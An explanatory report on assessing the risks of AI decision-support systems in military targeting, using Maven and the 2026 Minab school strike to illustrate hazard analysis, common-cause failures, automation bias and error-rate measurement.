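# Assessing the risk of AI-supported military decisions: reliability, cyberattack and human oversight

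## What AI does in military decisions and what a risk assessment asks

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person then takes. Armed forces use such systems to search satellite images and drone video, rank possible targets, match weapons to them, summarise intelligence reports and plan supply. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computer support for decisions to the 1970s, when programs relied on intricate decision trees. A program that follows fixed rules always gives the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) mentions a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An engineer can check that formula on paper. Newer systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and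 people often struggle to trace how an input led to an output, so planners have to test such a system to find out when it fails.

### From a satellite image to a strike

The targeting cycle is the process militaries use to choose, check and attack targets. Military doctrines divide it up differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing its effect. In practice the phases overlap and repeat.

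Suppose a commander has asked for options against an opponent's missile forces, and a satellite photographs a long building beside a military road. AI has probably played little part up to this point. Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in setting operational goals as more an aspiration than a fact. A computer-vision model, an AI program that finds and labels objects in pictures, then marks the building as a possible missile store. On the Maven Smart System, the main American platform for this work, the mark appears as a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.

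The software also shows the image alongside radar data, intercepted signals and written reports about the same place, and a language model may summarize the reports in a paragraph. If intelligence staff judge the building to be military, they add it to a database of thousands of possible targets. They keep a separate "no strike" list of places such as schools. Each entry in the American database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Maven can then rank the entries by importance.

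Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, handles a target once it has been identified. A specialist called a weaponeer matches the target with a munition. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, the plans staff build the target into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will fly. Maven software also proposes options, listing the available aircraft and other weapons and comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, describes reports that the Pentagon also uses AI to evaluate whether a strike would be lawful. A person, usually a three-star commander, decides whether to approve the strike. After the attack, software helps staff to estimate the damage.

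A person can say no at several of these points, but what that person sees depends on what the software did earlier. A ranking draws attention to some sites and away from others, and an analyst may never see a building that the vision model fails to mark. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" with caution for a related reason. They argue that in many instances such systems appear to diminish the human role.

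### Decision support, autonomous weapons and kinds of model

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish it from decision support by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. An assessment of decision support therefore has to cover the people who use the software as well as the software itself, and in particular whether they can challenge or disregard its output.

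The boundary between supporting a decision and making it can depend on a system's settings. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets by itself. Over-reliance can also blur the boundary, because a reviewer who approves every recommendation without reading it is not checking the system's output.

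The type of model matters in decision support. An image classifier has a narrow job, such as labelling vehicles in aerial pictures, and developers often train it on pictures from that domain. A tester can compare its labels with what was really there. A large language model learns from a very broad body of text and produces text, such as a summary, an answer to a question or a proposed plan. This output is harder to score, because two good summaries of the same reports may share hardly a sentence. Wood and colleagues conclude that a criticism of one type of military AI need not apply to another. The same holds for praise, since a good score at finding tanks in photographs is no evidence about the quality of written plans.

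Maven combines both types, and accounts differ on what its language model does. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested targets and ranked them. Defense One replies that Claude is an add-on that does not recommend targets directly and is best understood as a sophisticated interface to other components, many of them older than any language model. That may understate Claude's role, since a former chief technology officer for Maven, cited by CSIS, said that language models can absorb thousands of detections from vision models, find patterns across time and help analysts develop courses of action. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use. On either account, each component needs its own tests, and the results for one language model do not apply to its successor.

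### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts review drone footage, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts. Google, the original AI contractor, withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. By 2024, the version at CENTCOM drew on 179 data sources. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. All US combatant commands now use the platform, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting.

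The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known use of such a system in war. Its figures need careful reading because published accounts mix three different counts.

The number of targets that American forces struck is much better documented than the number that AI recommended. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that AI recommended "hundreds" during the planning, based on two unnamed sources. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Sentinel's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 by 6 April, but not how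 many of them AI had recommended.

The total number of strikes is a third quantity, because forces may hit one target several times. An Israeli official told the Washington Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, or about 1.8 strikes per target. The number of flights is another separate quantity. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists targets struck and combat flights on separate lines, with more than 11,000 of each.

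Published accounts can confuse targets, strikes and AI recommendations. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days", but the summary line of the Breaking Defense article that quotes him, *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, gives 13,000 airstrikes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write of 13,000 total strikes, and of Maven and Claude generating and prioritising roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Caine described the same opening attack as the result of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against that set of targets. To calculate the system's error rate, an assessor has to divide its wrong recommendations by all its recommendations. The number of targets struck cannot replace the total number of recommendations, because it includes targets that people found without AI and leaves out recommendations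 that people rejected.

### The case for use and the main worry

Commanders stress the speed of AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools turn work of hours or even days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Another advantage is the volume of data AI can process. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, so without software much of what sensors collect goes unseen. The most quoted figure is the reduction in staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS notes that the 20-person figure comes from a series of exercises. The comparison covers only staffing and gives no error rate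 for either group.

Stanley also claims that people and machines that check each other will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. This is plausible where the two fail in different ways and the person has time to check the machine's work.

The main worry is that checks may not keep pace with AI output. Three people who know the American vetting process told the Washington Post that, given the speed and scale of the campaign, older targets may not have received updated vetting. Defense One infers from the strike on a girls' school in Minab that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. A former senior defence official cautioned against that inference, and no public evidence establishes whether AI played a part in the strike. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed in the war.

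Testing may also be falling behind. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities that evaluate their models.

### Reliability, hazard and risk

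Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated task correctly, under stated conditions, for a stated period. A hazard is a state of the whole system, including its people, that can lead to harm. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability.

Software can be reliable and still present a hazard. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks years after the army left it and families moved in. Software that retrieves and ranks the entry as its designers intended is reliable at its task, but the out-of-date entry is a hazard if it is on an approved list. The size of the risk depends on how many people live there and how likely it is that someone checks a recent image before the attack. Reliability at a task also does not show that the task serves the war's purpose. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, told O'Connor (2026),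 in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring victory, and that leaders have confused such strikes with victory.

Because the definition specifies a task and conditions, reliability is a property of a system in a particular use. Early in Maven's history, its detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Lawfare, but during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A tool with that record can be useful as an extra pair of eyes for people already watching the video, but it would be a very poor basis for a target list.

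The same reasoning separates logistics from strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an AI system that would help keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. If it wrongly forecasts a shortage, a truck makes a wasted journey and a planner can correct the next delivery. Equally frequent errors in a list of buildings to bomb kill people, which can't be undone. Logistics errors can also be serious, for example if a battery runs out of shells under attack. The name "Maven" now covers both budgeting and air strikes, so an approval of "Maven" as a whole would mean little.

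### What makes a scenario critical

Four features make a decision critical, and each can make the others worse. The first is lack of time. The first day's 1,000 targets average one every 86 seconds, but most of the work on them may have been done long before. Targets that appear during the fighting allow no such preparation. Caine counted more than 4,000 of these, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets, 13 American Troops Killed In Iran War*, or on average more than 100 a day. The second feature is severe or irreversible harm, which leaves no chance to learn from a first mistake and correct it. The third is poor information, such as old images, ground hidden by clouds and conflicting reports. The fourth is an active opponent, who hides launchers, builds decoys and may tamper with the data that a system receives. Unlike bad weather, an opponent looks for a system's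 weak points and will repeat whatever deception works.

A planned strike on a remote, long-observed missile base has perhaps two of these features, while a strike on a launcher that has just appeared beside an apartment block, seen in a single blurred image, has all four.

### A running example

The following case and its figures are invented. A system screens 1,000 sites a day in a conflict area. Of these, 100 are military objects and 900 are homes, workshops, schools and farms. The system flags 90% of the military objects and 5% of the other sites. An analyst reviews the flags, often with only minutes for each, and passes some on to a commander as possible targets.

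The two percentages describe the system's performance under test conditions. The split of 100 to 900 describes the area, and would be different in another province or a month later. The example also assumes a true count of the military sites, which no real headquarters has.

Before anyone uses such a system, an assessment has to answer six questions about it:

- What can go wrong, in the software, in the data, and among the people who use them?
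- How often does each kind of error happen, and how sure can anyone be of that number?
- Under which conditions do the test results hold, and what happens in a new region, in winter, or with a different sensor?
- Who could cause an error on purpose, and what access would they need?
- Who would notice a wrong flag, and would they have the time and the independent information to stop it?
- Who has the authority to accept the risk that remains, and will that person answer for it?

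## Finding the ways a decision can go wrong

Engineers use hazard analysis, a structured search for possible accidents, before a system goes into use and again when it changes. For an AI decision-support system, the analysis produces a list of the ways a decision could go wrong, with a safeguard against each and a person responsible for that safeguard. Testers need this list to know which errors to measure, although it contains no error rates itself.

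### From the decision back to its hazards

The assessor identifies the decision before examining the software. In the hypothetical example of a system that screens 1,000 sites a day, the analyst decides whether to pass a flagged site to the commander as a possible target. A vague description such as "support targeting" would not specify who decides or what information they use.

Next, the assessor lists the losses that the commander refuses to accept. One is civilians dying because forces attack a building by mistake. Another is the force's own troops dying under fire from a launcher that the system failed to flag. Both belong on the list because a measure against one can worsen the other. A setting that makes the software flag fewer homes, for instance, will usually make it miss more launchers. The assessor then works back from each loss to the hazards that could lead to it. One hazard that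 can lead to civilian deaths is a site with no military use being on the approved target list. This can happen because the AI mislabels a site, but also because a database entry is old, someone mistypes a coordinate or a family moves into an empty barracks.

The assessor then draws a diagram of how data and authority flow. In the example, data goes from the satellite to the vision model, the analyst's screen and then the commander. Authority runs mostly the other way. The commander sets the priorities, the analyst accepts or rejects each flag, and an administrator chooses how confident the model must be before it raises a flag. The diagram must also include organisations outside the headquarters, such as the agency that maintains the database and the company that updates the software. The assessor should watch the staff at work, because the official procedure may include checks that they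 no longer make.

For each arrow in the drawing, the assessor asks what would happen if the information were wrong, missing, late or misread. On the arrow from the database to the analyst, for example, the entry may be wrong because a factory has closed. A note about the closure may be missing because its author typed it into another system. A new image may arrive an hour after the commander's approval. The analyst may mistake the date someone last opened the entry for the date someone last compared it with an image. Each answer leads to a requirement and someone responsible for meeting it. To guard against the misread date, the software team could display the date of the last comparison beside the site's name and block any site whose comparison is older than a limit set by the commander.

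### Starting from parts or from decisions

Failure mode and effects analysis is the older of two common ways to organise this search. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949. An assessor lists the parts of a system and, for each part, the ways it can fail, the effects on connected parts, and how the failure would be noticed. For instance, a dead row of detectors in a satellite camera leaves a dark stripe across the image, and the vision model misses a launcher under the stripe. An automatic test of image quality should catch the fault. The method works well for equipment, where engineers often know how frequently a part breaks.

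Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the decisions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method and explains it with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). After listing the losses and hazards and diagramming who controls what, the assessor examines each instruction in the diagram. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways: someone gives it when they should not, fails to give it when they should, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lets it run too long or stop too soon. A commander might approve a strike on a building full of families, fail to cancel one after a new image shows a playground, approve a target before the legal review comes back, or leave an approval in force for weeks while the building changes hands.

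The assessor then asks why a competent person would do this. In STPA, much of the explanation is what that person believes about the world. For example, the commander may believe that someone has compared the database entry with a recent picture. So the assessor traces where that belief came from and what could have corrected it.

The two methods differ most over accidents in which no component fails. If a database entry is out of date, every component can work as designed and the missile can hit the coordinates it was given, so an assessor who examines only hardware and code will find no failed part. A careful team can cover this case by listing "entry out of date" as a failure of the database, and many teams would. One group's mistaken belief that another group is doing the checking is much harder to fit into a list of parts.

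STPA also has weaknesses. It does not produce probabilities, and its results depend on how well the team knows the staff's real habits. Using both methods makes sense for a targeting system, with STPA for the decisions and failure mode and effects analysis for the sensors and data links.

### How MIL-STD-882E ranks a hazard

MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's 2012 system safety standard, ranks hazards by combining a severity category with a probability level. "Catastrophic" covers death and permanent total disability. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability and injuries that may hospitalize at least three people. "Marginal" covers injuries that cause at least one lost workday, and "negligible" covers those that cause none. The standard also has thresholds for damage to property and the environment.

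| Probability over the life of the item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies when the hazard can no longer occur. The standard's appendix suggests probabilities for the other levels. For example, "remote" is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "improbable" is below one in a million.

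These scales suit equipment better than targeting. A wrong strike on an inhabited building is catastrophic by definition, so its risk rating cannot fall below "medium" unless someone eliminates the hazard. The highest severity category also starts at a single death, so an error that kills one person gets the same severity rating as an error that kills 150. A planner who wants to distinguish them has to add categories.

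Probability is harder to estimate. Engineers can run a thousand identical pumps and count how many fail, but software does not wear out, and a fault in it will produce the same error whenever the same conditions recur. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is difficult at best to determine, and historical data cannot be used to determine it. For software, an assessor therefore combines severity with a control category instead of probability. The category describes how much authority the software has and how much opportunity anyone has to intervene.

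The five control categories, from most to least authority, are autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault-tolerant, influential and no safety impact. A program manager may be tempted to call a targeting tool "influential" because it only informs a person, which would reduce the work required of the developers. For a catastrophic hazard, developers of influential software must analyse its requirements and architecture and test it in depth. Developers of fault-tolerant software must also analyse the design, and developers of autonomous or semi-autonomous software must analyse both the design and the code. The fault-tolerant category includes software that generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, if the system has several independent safeguards. If the human reviewer is one of those safeguards, the assessor has to show that this person can detect an error and has time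 to stop it.

Learned software makes both halves of the scheme harder to apply. No line of code in a vision model defines a school, so an engineer cannot learn by reading the code which schools the model will mistake for barracks. The model's error rate also depends on the kind of site it is classifying. In the invented example, the system wrongly flags 5% of non-military sites overall, but it could make almost no errors on farms and a great many on walled compounds. An opponent can seek out the sites that cause errors, and a supplier can replace the model during a war. A single probability for the "life of the item" therefore means little. An assessor can defend a probability for one version of the software in stated operating conditions, and should revise it when either changes.

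### Failure modes from collection to feedback

The table below follows one recommendation from data collection to the assessment after a strike. The examples are invented. The last column gives a check that does not depend on whatever failed.

| Stage | Failure mode | How it could mislead a decision | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing intelligence | Stale data | A database lists a barracks that became a clinic years ago | Compare the entry with a recent image before approval |
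| Sensing | Sensor error | Haze hides the markings on a bus | Use a second type of sensor, or wait |
| Labelling | Misclassification | The model marks a grain store as a missile store | Have an analyst judge the image before seeing the label |
| Scoring | Misleading confidence | The screen shows 95% for a kind of building that the model gets right half the time | Compare past scores with known results for similar sites |
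| Display | Poor display | A bright box surrounds the building, while the image's date sits in a menu | Watch real users try to find the date under time pressure |
| Review and approval | Hurried review | A reviewer approves a site without opening the reports behind it | Limit the number of sites per hour and allow postponement |
| Assessment after the strike | Missing feedback | Staff record a direct hit and never learn who was inside | Have a separate team establish who died and correct the database |

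These failures often occur together. Stale data does the most damage when the display hides its age and the reviewer is in a hurry. Without feedback, the same stale entry remains for the next planner. Experiments on automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong, give some idea of how often a reviewer would catch such errors.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, such as bad data shared by the AI and its reviewer. It can make a series of checks much weaker than it looks. In the invented example, the AI wrongly flags 5% of 900 non-military sites, or 45 a day. Suppose the analyst stops 99% of these false flags, and a second reviewer stops 99% of those the analyst misses. If their mistakes are independent, 45 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0045 wrong sites reach the commander each day, or one in about 222 days.

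Now suppose that one false flag in 1,000 comes from an outdated database entry, and that both reviewers use this database as their reference. Neither has a reason to object, so all of these flags get through. That adds 45 × 0.001 = 0.045 wrong targets a day, or about one every 22 days. This shared fault produces ten times as many wrong targets as all the independent mistakes together. A third reviewer using the same database would not catch any of the errors it causes.

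To find such faults, an assessor can list what each pair of safeguards has in common, such as data, software, training or time. The assessor then checks which safeguards would still work if each shared item failed.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a higher count of at least 168 dead, from United Nations and Iranian officials.

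The change in the site's use is the best-documented part of the story because anyone can buy the satellite images. The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis that found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times describes walls and entrances that appear complete by 2017, and a 2018 image showing painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

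What happened inside the American military is much less certain, because almost everything known about it comes from unnamed officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon has not released. Lawfare identifies it as an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, a fact-finding inquiry ordered by a commander, and notes that a general outside the chain of command leads it. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, also from unnamed sources, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The causes were still unstated on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий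 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional news item partly based on The Atlantic, and no news of a release had appeared by 3 December. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but it would have no effect while the Pentagon calls the investigation unfinished.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites people familiar with the inquiry, who said an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database planners use to develop targets, and the analyst's remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated its entry. The article also cites an earlier New York Times report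 that an analyst had told one other person the building looked like a school, and that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites another New York Times report that, according to the inquiry's preliminary findings, CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

In late February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this left less time to settle the target list. Staff loaded the school site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry said that Maven did much of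 this work in several minutes.

The same officials said that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. According to the article, it is unclear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, these staff had dropped a check, or made it less carefully, because they believed the software was doing it.

Hegseth had also cut most of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams. These specialists map where civilians live and work around a target, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. People with direct knowledge put the reduction at roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff, and CENTCOM's team fell from ten people to one. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* also cites an unnamed US official who said that only one CENTCOM staff member had this job. No team member reviewed the Minab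 site before the strike. The officials attributed this to both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such a review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years.

### Human error or over-reliance on AI

Within three weeks of the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists had caused it. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, said the compound was a fixed site, probably on a list the military had built up over decades, whereas the Pentagon mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Intelligence staff missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, and that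 a simple internet search might have prevented it.

Marta Bo, a legal researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, reached a similar view in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Relying on the New York Times, she considered human error the key factor and thought Anthropic's model Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause.

In the later account, officials involved in the inquiry list over-reliance on Maven as one of several causes. This account conflicts with Albergotti's less than the headlines suggest. The wrong classification existed before Maven processed it, and no public evidence indicates that a vision model labelled the school as military. The inquiry's criticism of AI is about why nobody corrected the mistake in the final weeks. Albergotti's own article quotes Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, on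 the risk that relying on machine outputs will cut short human review.

Neither account deserves full confidence. Albergotti's sources spoke before the investigation was complete. The later sources took part in it, so they were better placed to know, but no named official has confirmed what they said about Maven. Some people inside the military may also prefer to share the blame with a contractor. Amnesty International USA complained after four months that there was no further information on AI's possible part in the targeting. It also noted that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted he did not know whether or how the military used his company's software to select targets in Iran.

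Palantir has an obvious interest too. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data its software uses or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence the software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand the tools differently from how the contract defines them.

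The company's reply is compatible with the officials' account. Palantir may have had no duty to detect stale data, and some CENTCOM staff may still have relied on Maven to do it. But Bo writes that platforms of this type can flag the age of data and prompt further verification. The staff's expectation had some basis if CENTCOM's version had such a function, which someone would have had to configure; otherwise, they were relying on a feature that did not exist.

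According to a Jerusalem Post headline from May, reproduced in WorldBrief's *US derailed Iran’s strategy that was 47 years in the making* (2026), CENTCOM's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the school was on an active missile base. If true, this would change the whole analysis, but the satellite images of a separate, walled school count against it. Human Rights Watch observed in March that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds.

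The legal duty does not depend on who or what made the mistake. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Bo argues that the use of old data was preventable, and that failing to configure an AI platform properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

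### What an assessor could have found before the strike

Several of the hazards behind the missile strike on this school were visible before the war, and some were in official documents, although an assessor could not have predicted the strike itself.

Old target data was a familiar problem by 2025, and an assessor could have used the record to consider what would happen if an entry was wrong. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s some data on places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old. From 2017, staff updated several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and updating the critical information took more than a year. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described MIDB's deficiencies as long-standing.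 Its partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

At least two systems in which analysts record remarks about images have historically had no link to the targeting database. A diagram of how data flows from analysts to commanders would have exposed this gap. Giving one person the job of copying the remarks into the database every week could have closed it without a technical fix.

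STPA would also have led an assessor to ask who checks the age of the data. CENTCOM's staff might have said that Maven did, while Palantir might have said that it was the government's job. Neither answer would have seemed alarming by itself, but together they would have shown that nobody was performing this safety task.

The remaining safeguards, review by the civilian-harm team and target vetting, were both optional. US doctrine does not require vetting, in which officials look again at disputed classifications and new images, although one former official called it "unthinkable" to omit it on the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that CENTCOM did vet targets before the operations, which makes the use of old images harder to explain. Optional checks are easy to shorten when time runs out, so a single compressed schedule can weaken all of them together, which would be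 a common-cause failure.

The feedback after the strike was also incomplete. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a CNN report that the military completed two phases of damage assessment within a week and confirmed that American forces had hit the school. According to that report, the Pentagon never authorised the third phase, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all available information to find the causes. This phase is separate from the 15-6 investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* carries the same CNN story. Without a finding on causes, the people who maintain the database cannot tell which other entries might have the same fault. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there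 was still no final accounting.

### What hindsight makes too easy

People who know how an event ended tend to overrate how predictable it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave readers accounts of historical episodes and told some of them the outcome. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than did readers who were not told an outcome. This bias may affect several common claims about Minab.

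An internet search would probably have revealed the school, since Albergotti mentions that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. But planners did not know which building to look up, so they would have had to search for every target on the list. Some searches would have raised doubts about real military sites. If that happened for one site in 20 (an invented figure), a list of 1,000 targets would produce about 50 doubts for someone to resolve. Resolving them would be manageable over a few weeks but difficult if left until the last night.

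The size of the list is a poor reason not to check every entry, however. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes, again an invented figure, to compare a target's entry with a recent image. A thousand comparisons would take about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for ten analysts. Obtaining recent images of every site is harder, and took a special effort in the North Korean case.

It is also uncertain whether the civilian-harm team would have saved the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials believe the abolished policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. This claim about total harm is easier to defend than a claim about one building. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the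 site. Even at its full strength of ten, the team would have had about 100 sites per person on a list of 1,000. The cuts probably removed a chance of catching the error, but nobody can say how large that chance was.

The analyst's remark is easier to recognise as a warning now than it was in 2019, when it was one remark among others. There are no public figures on how many such remarks analysts make or how many turn out to be mistaken. The failure of the repeated reviews in the following years is harder to excuse, because each review gave someone a new reason to look at the building.

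Even without Maven, planners might not have spared the school. The database entry would still have been wrong, and Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt it. A slower process might have given someone time to compare them, or the staff might have spent the extra hours on other targets.

### The checking tools added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it or inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon introduced a related effort with agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself. Targeting experts hope for checks of this type, such as one that would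 compare targets with public sources like Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

These tools address a real hazard, and comparing entries with public maps has the advantage of using data from outside the military database. The only evidence that the tools work is one unnamed person's remark, with no count of the entries examined, the errors missed or the false alarms raised. Public maps can also be outdated or wrong, and an opponent can edit some of them.

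The tools also change the hazard analysis. Before the strike, some staff expected Maven to flag stale data, although they had no clear basis for expecting this. The new functions give them a basis, and so a stronger reason to skip their own check. An assessor would therefore want to know what the functions miss, what the screen shows when they find nothing, and whether Palantir or CENTCOM is responsible for a stale entry they fail to flag.

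## Measuring how often the system is right

To measure a system's errors, testers run it on sites whose true nature they already know and count the results. For the invented system that screens 1,000 sites a day, one day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not military | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

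The system classifies 945 of the 1,000 sites correctly (90 + 855), so its accuracy is 94.5%. But a program that never flagged anything would miss every launcher and still score 90%, because it would be right about all 900 non-military sites. Overall accuracy also gives a missed launcher and a wrongly flagged clinic the same weight.

An assessor therefore needs separate rates. The detection rate, which engineers call recall, is the share of military objects that the system flags, here 90%. The false flag rate is the share of non-military objects that it wrongly flags, here 45/900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90/135, or about 67%. An analyst who has just received a flag needs the precision, because it is the chance that the flag is right. A supplier can truthfully advertise the 5% false flag rate even though the same 45 mistakes make up a third of all flags.

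The Patriot air-defence system provides a real example from the 2003 Iraq war, when officials believed that its missiles had shot down two friendly aircraft. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an Army officer defended the system by saying that coalition aircraft had flown more than 15,800 sorties by mid-April and that Patriot had correctly held fire on about 99.8% of them. (Two errors in 15,800 sorties would put the figure closer to 99.99%.) The U.S. Army Research Laboratory instead divided the two friendly-fire incidents by the number of times Patriot had engaged anything, and reported an "unacceptable" rate of 18%, which implies only about 11 engagements. Both calculations are legitimate, but a pilot would use the officer's to judge how likely Patriot is to fire on a given flight, while a commander would use the laboratory's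 to judge how often a decision to fire was wrong.

A stricter confidence setting reduces false flags but misses more military objects. Suppose it flags 80% of the military objects and 1% of the other sites (invented figures again). It produces 80 correct flags and 9 false ones, so precision rises to 90%, but the system now misses 20 military objects a day instead of 10. Statistics alone cannot show which setting is better, because that depends on how much harm a missed launcher and a strike on a home would each cause.

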